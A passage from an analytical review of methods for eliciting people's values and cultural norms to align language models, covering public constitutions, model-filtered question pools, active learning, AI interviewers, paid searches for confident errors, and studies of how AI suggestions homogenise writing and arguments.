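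Huang and colleagues found that the public's constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half of their ideas. The public's principles dealt more with objectivity and the needs of people with disabilities, and they more often described good behaviour than bad. They included nothing close to Anthropic's principles on what is suitable for children or on avoiding the impression of medical expertise.

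Some of the overlap came from the seed statements. The researchers think the seeds are unlikely to have made a material difference, because there were 275 statements in the end and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. Yet at least five of the seven seeds they took from Anthropic's constitution reappear almost word for word in the public's. One is a rule against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty. Participants voted for it, so they presumably approve of it, but it is unclear whether many Americans would have thought of slavery if asked to suggest a rule for a chatbot.

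The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on a broad knowledge test (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. Individual principles sometimes had visible effects. Participants had approved a rule favouring the "least scary" response, and the public's model refused to tell a scary story about death, while the other model told one.

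Participants chose the principles but not the training prompts. Both models were trained on the same set of harmful prompts, and Huang and colleagues say that prompts tailored to the public's principles might have worked better. A principle about disability, for example, can affect training only if some prompt produces two responses that differ in how well they follow it. The effect of any one principle is also uncertain. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing constitutions, reports that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows a specific principle after this kind of training.

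CIP's *Community Models* describes a later project that offered the process to much smaller groups. Members again propose principles and vote on them, but the model gets no further training. Instead, it drafts an answer to each question, checks the draft against the group's constitution and revises it. CIP's *Community Model Library* lists the resulting models, including ones for Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and Moroccan entrepreneurs, and two based on quotations from film directors.

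One of the groups, the Second Life Project, brings together people who have returned from long prison terms. Standard advice often puts former prisoners at risk, and a therapist who works for a parole department can pass on what a client says to a parole agent. The members therefore wanted a model that would always recommend a lawyer before a parole officer. CIP thinks outside experts would have been unlikely to identify this need.

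Most contributions were less specific. CIP noticed that people tend to name abstract values before concrete needs, because it is much easier to agree that an AI should be fair or respectful than to say what this would look like or where current models fall short. Members also made little use of the finished models, partly because people can get what they want from an ordinary chatbot by asking for it. CIP now suggests starting with prompts that existing models get wrong for the community. This would direct people to gaps in the models' knowledge, and might draw out more rules like the one about parole officers.

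### A pool that models have filtered

In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) let informants choose from questions the researchers had prepared, to reduce the informants' workload and keep question quality consistent. Their dataset, Re3Culture, draws on more than 700 people, with over 150 each from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

The candidate questions came from real conversations with chatbots, descriptions of customs on social media, the PRISM prompts and several other collections, some of them synthetic. Language models then filtered them in four steps:

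1. GPT-5.2 kept a question only if values or social norms had to decide the answer. It dropped questions that facts could settle, and those where the user had already decided what to do and only wanted help with the wording.
2. GPT-5.2 searched the web for discussions of the situation and scored how plausible it was in real life. Questions with a score below 3 out of 5 dropped out.
3. Several models answered each question while playing members of different cultures. The question survived if the answers differed enough in their values, conclusions or reasons.
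4. A model checked that the question involved a real trade-off between values from established theories, including Schwartz's.

The researchers tested the first step on 100 hand-labelled questions. GPT-5.2 kept 43 of the 55 that belonged in the pool (78%).

The web search and the role-play may have done more harm, because they probably removed the questions on subjects that models have learned least about. A custom that people rarely discuss online will tend to look implausible. And if a model hasn't learned that Japanese and Korean families handle some duty differently, it will give the same answer in both roles, and the role-play may remove the question. Eriksson and colleagues found that models tend to understate such differences. Yao and colleagues conclude that simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones. When models played members of the four cultures, their answers varied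 less than the participants' answers, and in nearly all cases were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what the participants personally valued.

After all this, each informant picked one of 15 broad topics and one of more than 100 subtopics, wrote three to five principles about how people in her culture should behave in that area, and ranked them. She then chose a question from the pool and had to rate it on how important the values involved were in her culture, how differently other cultures would judge the matter, and how plausible the situation was. If she rated it below 4 on any of the three scales, she had to choose another.

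This let informants reject questions, which respondents to an ordinary questionnaire cannot do. But someone who wants to get on with a paid task has a reason to rate generously. Cultural distinctiveness is also hard to rate for someone who has lived in only one place, since the norms she takes most for granted may seem universal to her. The distinctiveness scale also works against norms that neighbouring cultures share, however important they are. If Chinese and Korean informants both care deeply about looking after elderly parents, they might each reject a question about it because people in the other culture would give the same answer.

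Informants in all four cultures chose family, education, work and personal life decisions most often, and arts, the environment and religion less often. The differences between cultures were small. Compared with the average of the four, Chinese informants chose family and kinship 1.27 percentage points more often, and Singaporeans chose religion 2.07 points and politics 2.05 points more often. The cultures differed more within the broad topics. For example, informants from all four cultures chose arts and traditions about equally often but tended to pick different subtopics. A dataset can therefore look balanced by broad topic and still cover different situations in each place. The filter may have made the cultures look more alike than they are, since all informants chose from the same list of topics and from pools that had passed the same tests.

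The strongest results concern how people apply their values to a situation. Each participant had also filled in a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values. The researchers compared how each participant ranked pairs of values for a particular situation with how her questionnaire ordered the same pairs. The two matched about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because a language model had to translate the values participants chose themselves into Schwartz's ten. But even with a generous allowance for this noise, the questionnaire would be a weak guide to what someone thinks should happen in a concrete case.

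The order of values also changed with the topic. On law, rights and social justice, informants gave conformity more weight than self-direction, Schwartz's term for independent thought and action (0.201 against 0.153). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction more weight (0.361 against 0.115). The topic distribution can therefore determine which value appears to rank first, even when informants' views stay the same. In a dataset with equal numbers of questions on the two topics, self-direction would average 0.257 and conformity 0.158. With nine questions on law for every one on life choices, conformity would lead by 0.192 to 0.174.

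Data on other topics can't fully make up for a missing one. Yao and colleagues found that informants' priorities were most alike within the same culture and topic, and differed more between topics even within a culture. Singaporeans' views on work are therefore a limited guide to their views on religion, and if informants had not chosen religion as a topic, a model would have had little data from which to learn those views.

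People's ratings may not reveal their values even when the topic matters to them. The same researchers had a model classify the reasons that participants gave in their comments on PRISM's values-guided and controversy-guided conversations. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. This is why informants in Re3Culture had to rank the relevant values before they wrote an answer. The rankings could separate people whose answers looked the same. One informant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first cared mainly about accuracy and the second about public safety and social order.

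It also matters which community members choose the topics. On the researchers' measure of distance between value profiles, demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, and whole cultures differed by 0.354. If all the informants in a country are young, or all come from the capital, the values they report may differ from their compatriots' values nearly as much as from those of people in another country.

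## The model chooses the questions

Informants who choose their own topics will often provide information the model already has. Suppose they answer 500 questions at three minutes each, and the model could already answer 400 of them correctly. At the $20 an hour that Ziems and colleagues paid, a researcher has spent 20 hours and $400 on answers that add little. The same money would buy many more useful answers if informants were asked only the questions the model would get wrong. This is a good argument for letting the model choose the questions, provided that it can predict its own errors.

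### Asking where the model is unsure

Active learning is a family of methods in which a program chooses what people teach it. In each round, the program gathers or writes candidate questions, estimates how uncertain it is about the answer to each, and asks a person the most uncertain one. It then either retrains on the answer or adds it to the text it reads before picking the next question.

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which often measures uncertainty by entropy. If a model gives probability $p(y\mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a question $x$, the entropy in bits is

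$$H(x)=-\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\log_2 p(y\mid x).$$

A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. With a 90% to 10% split the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and at complete certainty it is 0.

High entropy doesn't guarantee a useful answer, though. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, show this with the game of 20 Questions. Say the program is trying to guess a celebrity and knows that he is a man born in the 20th century. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is very uncertain (0.89 bits in their made-up example), but it would be almost as uncertain (0.88) if the program knew who he was. Whether he is European is also very uncertain (0.97), but knowing who he is would nearly settle it (0.17). The difference between the two figures is the expected information gain:

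$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H\bigl[p(y\mid x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Bigl[H\bigl[p(y\mid\theta,x)\bigr]\Bigr],$$

where $\theta$ is whatever the program wants to learn. The gain is 0.01 bits for the question about metal and 0.80 for the one about Europe. Similarly, a model may be unable to predict whether a Javanese informant takes sugar in her tea, but her answer won't help it learn what her relatives expect of a guest.

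BED-LLM estimates the gain by having a model list possible celebrities, dropping those that contradict earlier answers, and predicting how each remaining candidate would answer each question. With GPT-4o as the guesser, it found the right celebrity 86% of the time, compared with 64% when it chose questions by entropy and 45% when GPT-4o made up its own questions. In a test that allowed five questions to work out someone's taste in films, information gain helped less and entropy didn't help at all. Models also generated the answers, so it is unclear how much the method would help with real informants. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) reports that choosing questions by information gain improved predictions on three datasets.

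In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) also let the program choose whom to ask. It picks a question from a fixed pool of survey questions, groups people who are likely to answer alike, asks the person at the centre of each group, and predicts everyone else's answer. On one survey, with only 10% of respondents answering, the method improved predictions for the whole population by more than 12% in relative terms. But the predicted answer may be wrong for someone far from the centre of her group.

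Both formulas need a probability for every possible answer, which is easy to get for multiple-choice questions but hard for an open question about a custom. "Elders give the children money" and "older relatives hand out cash" mean the same thing, but a naive calculation would count them as different answers. A researcher can instead have the model write an answer, then show it the question and answer together and ask whether the answer is correct. The probability it gives to "yes" is its confidence score. The researcher can then set a threshold, as Ziems and colleagues do in Culture Explorer, and send informants the questions that score below it.

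Low confidence differs from high entropy. If a model gives its answer a 10% chance of being correct, the entropy of "correct or incorrect" is as low as at 90%, but the question is still worth asking. The confidence score also has to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are correct.

### A model interviews one person

In traditional active learning, a model picks examples from a pool that someone has prepared. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a model write the questions instead, a method they called Generative Active Task Elicitation (GATE).

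In the study, 388 people each had five minutes to convey their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. In the GATE groups, GPT-4 wrote either sample cases for people to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open questions, taking their earlier answers into account. Another group wrote a paragraph about their preferences. For the articles subject only, two more groups judged existing articles, which the software picked either at random or to cover a variety of topics.

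GPT-4 then used what each person had provided to estimate the probability that she would say yes to each new case. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 when she said yes and 0.2 when she said no. The researchers measured how much this score improved over the five minutes.

GATE beat the written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons of the final score, and in 7 of 10 when the score also counted speed. On preferences about articles, open questions did significantly better than having people judge existing articles. On the question about stealing bread, the advantage over a written paragraph wasn't significant, with about 30 people per method. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

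Questions may help because people overestimate how completely they have described their preferences. Participants who wrote a paragraph about their preferences in articles rated its coverage at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but at 3.9 after seeing the test cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

Participants had very little control over the topics. The researchers chose the subject, GPT-4 chose the questions, and participants were instructed not to ask the chatbot anything because it couldn't respond. Someone who thought bread was the wrong place to start on the ethics of theft could say so in an answer, but couldn't make GPT-4 ask about something else.

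GPT-4 didn't calculate its uncertainty either. Li and colleagues prompted it to ask whatever would reveal the most. In trial runs with simulated users, they found no significant difference between picking existing articles by uncertainty and picking them at random, which slightly weakens the case for using uncertainty.

A more recent test is less encouraging about what adaptive questions add. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The model asked ten open questions on fixed psychological themes, then three to five follow-ups based on the answers. Each person also answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict those answers from the interview.

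GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. For the 26 people who also answered four standard follow-up questions, GPT-5 scored 40.2% with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the standard ones, a difference well within the margin of error. A second model checked 453 wrong predictions and found that in 85% of them, nothing in the interview pointed to the person's choice over the alternatives. The interviews did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types.

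This fits Re3Culture's finding that people's general values barely predict their judgments in a particular situation. The interviewer had asked about people's lives and characters, and good follow-ups on those themes did not lead to the dilemmas. The sample was small, and the test concerned individual choices, which are harder to predict than what a whole community expects. An informant can describe a norm accurately and still break it herself. But the result suggests that covering the right situations in the interview matters more than having a model adapt the follow-ups.

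### Interviews on a large scale

A model can interview thousands of people at once. During one week in December 2025, after testing an AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026) draws on 80,508 interviews in 70 languages and 159 countries.

Anthropic set the main questions and Claude adapted the follow-ups, which changed some of the results. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what they hoped it would make possible, they talked about things like time with their families. Claude then classified the answers by each person's main wish. The most common was doing better work (18.8%), while 11.1% mainly wanted more free time.

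The follow-ups may have uncovered what people really wanted, or invited a loftier answer. Asking someone what lies behind a wish for faster emails suggests that there is a deeper wish. A comparison group without that follow-up would help to settle this. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active Claude users, and that asking about hopes before concerns may have made the answers more positive. All 80,508 people got the same main questions, all about AI, so interviewing more people did not change the topics.

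Direct comparisons with human interviewers are still rare and small. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained but non-expert person or an AI system. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got roughly 65% more text from each student. Students wrote longer answers per question to the human interviewers, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped questions.

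*AInterviewer* (2026) seems to describe the same experiment and identifies the interviewer as a small open model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. The human interviewers got slightly more specific answers (rated 3.8 against 3.5 out of 5), but the difference was not significant. A current model would probably do better. More text is not necessarily better evidence about a community, because an interviewer that types quickly can also go further into the wrong subject.

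### Moral Graph Elicitation

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used GPT-4 to interview 500 Americans, a representative sample by age, sex and politics, about subjects on which people disagree. The researchers wrote three scenarios in which someone asks a chatbot for help. A Christian girl is considering an abortion, a parent has a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and a third person wants to know what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. Each participant picked a scenario and told GPT-4 what the chatbot should consider in its reply.

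The researchers define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when making a choice, and that matter to her for more than practical reasons. If she is choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, whether it is open is a practical matter, but whether they can talk intimately there may reflect a value. People rarely describe their values this way, so GPT-4 helped them. It could ask about similar choices they had made, what good a rule was meant to protect, a time when they had lived by the value, or someone they admired for it. It then wrote a short "values card", which the participant could edit.

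Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a card, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". GPT-4 could therefore nearly always bring the conversation to the required form, but this does not establish that the card was the best account of what the person believed. Someone who says that abortion is murder may mean exactly that, and the method treats the statement as a slogan with a value underneath. Still, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and those who began with more ideological statements were no less likely to say that the process had captured what they cared about.

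GPT-4 had even more influence over the next step. It wrote stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the software linked the two values, producing a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. But the researchers had told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants read an argument for the change before judging it. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph, and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

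They also tested whether values from one scenario apply to others. Participants endorsed cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalise, but it could also mean that the cards are vague enough to fit almost anything. The software had also already selected cards that resembled the participant's own.

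The process took a median of 15 minutes, which is quick for a serious conversation about abortion. The researchers chose the three scenarios before the conversation began. GPT-4 could then explore a participant's reasons in depth, but if her most important values concerned the care of elderly parents, she had to express them through one of those scenarios or leave them out.

### Confident mistakes and missing questions

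When a model picks its questions by uncertainty, the result depends on how well it estimates that uncertainty. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that identifies cats in photographs. A person checks only the photos that the program marks as uncertain, so its confident mistakes go unnoticed. Researchers call these mistakes "unknown unknowns", and call errors among the photos marked uncertain "known unknowns".

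Language models make confident mistakes too. In the guessing games, Choudhury and colleagues found that models put far too much probability on a few possibilities, even when prompted for variety. GPT-4o also often suggested candidates that earlier answers had ruled out, and both problems grew worse as the game went on. Those were older models playing games, so the problem may be larger or smaller with current models and social norms. But Eriksson and colleagues' finding that newer models portray societies as too alike suggests a similar problem. A model that has learned a national custom may confidently assume that every village in the country follows it.

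In a hypothetical example of how this affects the choice of topics, all the informants come from one Javanese village, and a researcher could ask ten questions on each of three topics. Informants receive a question only if the model's confidence is below 0.4.

| Topic | Model's confidence | Answers it gets wrong | Informants who consider the topic important | Does the model ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
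| Farewell gifts for a colleague | 0.3 | 7 of 10 | 5% | Yes |
| Whom to visit first at Idul Fitri | 0.9 | 6 of 10 | 80% | No |
| A harvest ceremony found only in this village | No score | 10 of 10 | 60% | No, because it never proposes the topic |

The model's questions about farewell gifts, a third of those possible, can correct 7 of its 23 errors, or 30%. This figure falls to about 3% if each error is weighted by the share of informants who consider its topic important. The gifts then contribute 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, the visits 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 and the ceremony 10 × 0.6 = 6, so the corrected errors account for 0.35 out of 11.15.

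A threshold above 0.9 would include the questions about visits, but also most of the questions that the model can already answer, so it would save informants little time. Asking a small random share of the questions regardless of confidence would take less of their time. This would eventually expose the mistakes about visits, because six in ten of the model's answers about them would be wrong, when its confidence implies one in ten.

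Neither change would lead the model to ask about the ceremony, which isn't on its list and therefore has no score. An open question about farming might happen to lead someone to mention the ceremony, and the model could then ask more about it. This is much less likely with yes-or-no questions.

### Paying people to find the errors

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to look for confident errors made by programs that classify web pages. These programs help advertisers keep their ads away from hate speech or adult content.

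Hate speech shows why random checks are inefficient. If it appears on 0.1% of pages, a random sample of 20,000 contains about 20 pages of it. A classifier that is 95% accurate will miss about one of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless pages. Someone would have to read all 20,000 pages to find one example of the error that matters, which is missed hate speech. Checking only the pages where the classifier's confidence is low would find more errors, but not the ones it makes with high confidence.

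The researchers instead asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page it misclassified. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, decided what each page really contained.

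The researchers needed a few attempts to get the rules right. At first, workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's result immediately. Most of the pages workers then submitted were harmless ones that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find, and some workers cheated by submitting random pages. The researchers then created a separate task for finding hate speech that the classifier had missed.

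In the final version, the classifier had mislabeled 27% of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech, compared with 9% of the pages in the usual check, a random sample spread evenly across levels of confidence. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with complete confidence.

The errors workers found also followed patterns. A new classifier could learn to tell the two kinds of mistake apart, which would have been difficult if the pages had just been oddities. But training on these errors helped little with those from the usual check, and vice versa. The two methods found different weaknesses, so a researcher would probably want both.

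The same approach could work for customs. An informant would look for a question that the model answers confidently and wrongly, and would earn more the more confident the model was. She could expose its mistakes about whom to visit at Idul Fitri. She could also bring up the harvest ceremony, because she would again choose the topics herself instead of depending on the model's list.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* leaves more of the choice to the machine. Software finds simple rules describing when a classifier is confident, and workers see a rule and try to find exceptions. Applied to customs, this might mean telling an informant that the model is always confident about Indonesian weddings and asking her to find a case where it is wrong. This would probably make the search easier, but the software would again be choosing the topic.

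Moving from web pages to norms raises difficulties. Attenberg and colleagues assumed that nobody would dispute the right label for a page, but two villagers may well disagree about whom to visit first, and a judge from the capital may agree with the model. They also left open how best to train on the errors, since training a model on too many of its worst mistakes can make it worse overall. The payments also reward whatever the model gets wrong, so an obscure rule about farewell gifts would earn as much as a rule the whole village cherishes, unless the bonus also depended on how many other informants thought the topic important.

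## The model suggests the answers

An informant can choose the topic and still have little say over what goes on record if a model supplies the answers. Suppose the Javanese informant asks how to treat an uncle who refuses to forgive her at Idul Fitri. The model gives her four replies, all advising her to protect her feelings and keep her distance. She thinks the younger person should go back and ask for forgiveness again, but she can only pick the reply she dislikes least.

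Here the choice is too narrow, so the preference pair misrepresents her opinion even though it hasn't changed. The replies could also influence her. After reading four sensible paragraphs about keeping her distance, she may repeat some of that advice in her own answer, or come to agree with it. More varied replies would widen the choice, but to avoid influencing her, it may be better to show her no replies until she has answered.

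### Four versions of the same answer

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, compares the answers people want from a chatbot with the answers 21 models give. It places both on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

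The researchers put together 60 everyday prompts, including requests for productivity tips and for help talking to one's mother. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose one of four short responses to each, all written by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers had picked three of the responses so that two leaned towards opposite ends of a dimension of values and the third was balanced. The fourth was the model's default answer. For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of Inglehart and Welzel's, and for the rest it was individualism or gender roles.

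A secular-rational or self-expression response scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented one 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of the responses they chose, excluding the default. The 21 models generated open-ended answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell on these dimensions.

People's scores varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. Nearly all the models scored towards the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the scales in English, but some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

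Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English responses matched 41% of human preferences. They counted a person as matched if she scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both dimensions:

$$\text{share matched}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[x_i\ge\min_m x_m\ \text{ and }\ y_i\ge\min_m y_m\Bigr],$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are person $i$'s two scores, and $x_m$ and $y_m$ are those of model $m$. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one dimension.

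This figure is rough. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, so each of an American's two scores would rest on fewer than three choices on average. With so few choices, people's scores will scatter even if their preferences are similar, whereas the models' scores were averaged over all the prompts. The researchers had good reason to leave out the default, because it usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression and would have given that side two options out of four. But leaving it out also removed the cases where people were content with what a model normally writes. The default won 35% of the time in India and at least 45% in the other four countries, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

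### Negatively correlated sampling

A second measurement doesn't depend on people's scores. To collect preferences, developers usually have a model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, controlled by a setting called "temperature". Averaged across the models, only 15% of sets of four such answers included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one survival-oriented answer. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values. When a user wrote that he was procrastinating and wanted to chat, all four of GPT-4o's answers began "Of course!" and asked what was on his mind.

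Generating more answers is an inefficient solution. If each answer independently has a probability $p$ of being traditional, the chance of at least one in a set of $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a set of four answers has a 15% chance of including a traditional one, $p$ is about 4%. The set would need 23 answers to reach a 60% chance, and probably more in practice, since some prompts will almost never produce a traditional answer. People are unlikely to want to compare that many answers about procrastination.

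In negatively correlated sampling, an answer of one kind makes another of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. Zhang and colleagues did this by giving a single model the instruction: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes all four together, so each can depend on those before it. GPT-4o's new set on procrastination included a suggestion to work on the task for five minutes and a reminder that life isn't all about productivity. Averaged across the models, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction named neither value, so the models could already write such answers but did so less often by default.

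That still leaves 40% of sets without a traditional answer. When a model does generate diverse answers, the traditional ones may also be stereotypes of what a traditional person would want. The Javanese informant might now get a reply telling her to obey her uncle in everything, which isn't what she thinks either.

### Why training can't recover the missing preference

Suppose the chance that someone prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends on how traditional each is, $t$, and on everything else she likes about it, $q$:

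$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\bigl(w(t_a-t_b)+q_a-q_b\bigr).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $w$ measures how much she values tradition. If both answers are equally traditional, $t_a-t_b$ is zero and $w$ disappears from the formula. Her choices between such pairs may show that she likes short answers, but no number of them can show how much she values tradition.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with the opening prompts from PRISM, which participants had written themselves. They made three datasets with the same prompts but different candidate responses. One used separate samples from Llama 3.3 70B, another used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated samples from Llama. GPT-4o then played a person who cared only about a given value and chose the response in each set that best expressed it. The software broke ties arbitrarily.

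The researchers tried four ways of teaching two Llama models these preferences. The table gives results for the smaller model after fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then on preference pairs. Each figure is how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model's answer expressed the value better than the original model's answer. A score of 50% means training made no difference.

| Value to learn | Separate samples from one model | PRISM's original responses | Negatively correlated samples |
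|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

PRISM's participants could therefore raise any subject they liked, and a model trained on the responses they were offered would still have learned little about these values, although 61.6% for survival values is well above chance. Negatively correlated samples weren't always better. When the researchers put ten examples in the smaller model's prompt instead of training it, the score for survival values was 42.8% with negatively correlated samples and 49.4% with PRISM's responses.

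GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that its mistakes therefore matter less, because they were testing whether a model could learn GPT-4o's preferences, whatever those were. Their argument is reasonable for showing that narrow options hide a preference, but it doesn't establish that people with traditional values would like the trained model. The researchers consider their evidence weaker for the remedy than for the problem, because they tested the remedy on only two dimensions.

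### Who chose the prompts in Community Alignment

The same researchers used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Some prompts came from a model and others from the annotators. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to generate 1,146 opening prompts on uses they had selected, such as travel, writing and career advice, and professional translators put them into the other languages. Annotators began with these prompts and later wrote their own opening prompts. They also wrote every prompt after the first in each conversation. Since each conversation had two to four turns, annotators wrote at least half of the prompts.

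The instructions limited annotators' influence on the topics by telling them to keep all the prompts in a conversation related. If Llama opened with a question about a holiday itinerary, the annotator's next prompts would also be about the holiday. The researchers had also told Llama to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, among other subjects, so it was largely up to annotators to raise these. For their own prompts, annotators got the same suggested subjects as in PRISM's values-guided instruction.

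Llama also wrote all the candidate responses. In the first turn, annotators chose among a default response and three negatively correlated ones, and in later turns among four negatively correlated ones. The dataset therefore offers a wider range of values than PRISM, but a single model worded all of them.

### Suggestions that change the text

A wider choice doesn't help if the suggestions alter what people write. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own countries. Each wrote four short texts in English, three about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half, chosen at random, got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o whenever they paused.

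The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. This had little effect on which festival Indians chose: 3 of 24 wrote about Christmas without suggestions, and 5 of 36 did with them. The number who wrote about sushi rose from none to three. But the suggestions changed what people wrote about the festivals they chose. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would also fit Christmas.

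On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the average similarity between the Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple classifier could tell which country a writer came from 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them. For the emails about leave, which mention no festivals or dishes, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, though this test used only about a hundred emails. Indians moved further towards Americans' unaided style than Americans moved towards Indians'. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain it, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

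Indian participants had a reason to accept GPT-4o's suggestions, since they finished about 35% faster with them. Roughly half the characters in their texts came from the model. If an informant chose to write about Diwali, a dataset built this way would list it under festivals but lack much of what she knows about it.

A model can change people's arguments too. *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2026) studied comments by Indians and Americans on same-sex marriage and Islam. In the first phase, 234 people each wrote a comment, which GPT-4 later rewrote to be more constructive. In the second, 51 others each wrote two comments and had GPT-4 revise them as often as they liked before submitting them. GPT-4 then proposed which of Schwartz's values applied to parts of all 336 comments, before and after rewriting, and two of the researchers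 checked these labels.

The share of labels for security fell from 18.2% to 10.6%, and the share for tradition from 10.0% to 5.0%. Universalism, Schwartz's term for concern with equality and tolerance, rose from 29.6% to 42.7%, and benevolence, concern for other people's welfare, from 12.1% to 21.2%. The changes were largest among opponents of same-sex marriage, whose references to tradition fell from 29.9% to 9.4%. One Indian had written that legalising such marriages would harm the country's heritage and culture. In GPT-4's version, legalisation "wouldn't necessarily impact India's culture or heritage". Shahid and colleagues found that when the values in opponents' comments changed, the stance became more neutral or supportive in 91% of cases.

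The instructions explain some of this. They called for comments that were respectful and balanced and promoted understanding, so one would expect more tolerance. But they also included the writer's position, and a request for politeness doesn't justify reversing that position.

In the third phase, 180 other people chose which of two versions better reflected their own values, without knowing how either had been written. They read comments only from writers who shared their country and position. Overall, they chose GPT-4's version about 60% of the time, but opponents of same-sex marriage preferred the original 56.9% of the time in the US and 52.5% in India. Those majorities are narrow given how often the rewriting had changed the argument, so many readers may have been responding to GPT-4's better prose.

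Both studies measured the text, and neither asked the writers afterwards whether their views had changed. In Shahid and colleagues' first phase, the writers never approved the new version. Their results are most relevant to a researcher who has a model tidy up informants' answers, which could remove the values she wanted to collect.

### Suggestions that change judgments

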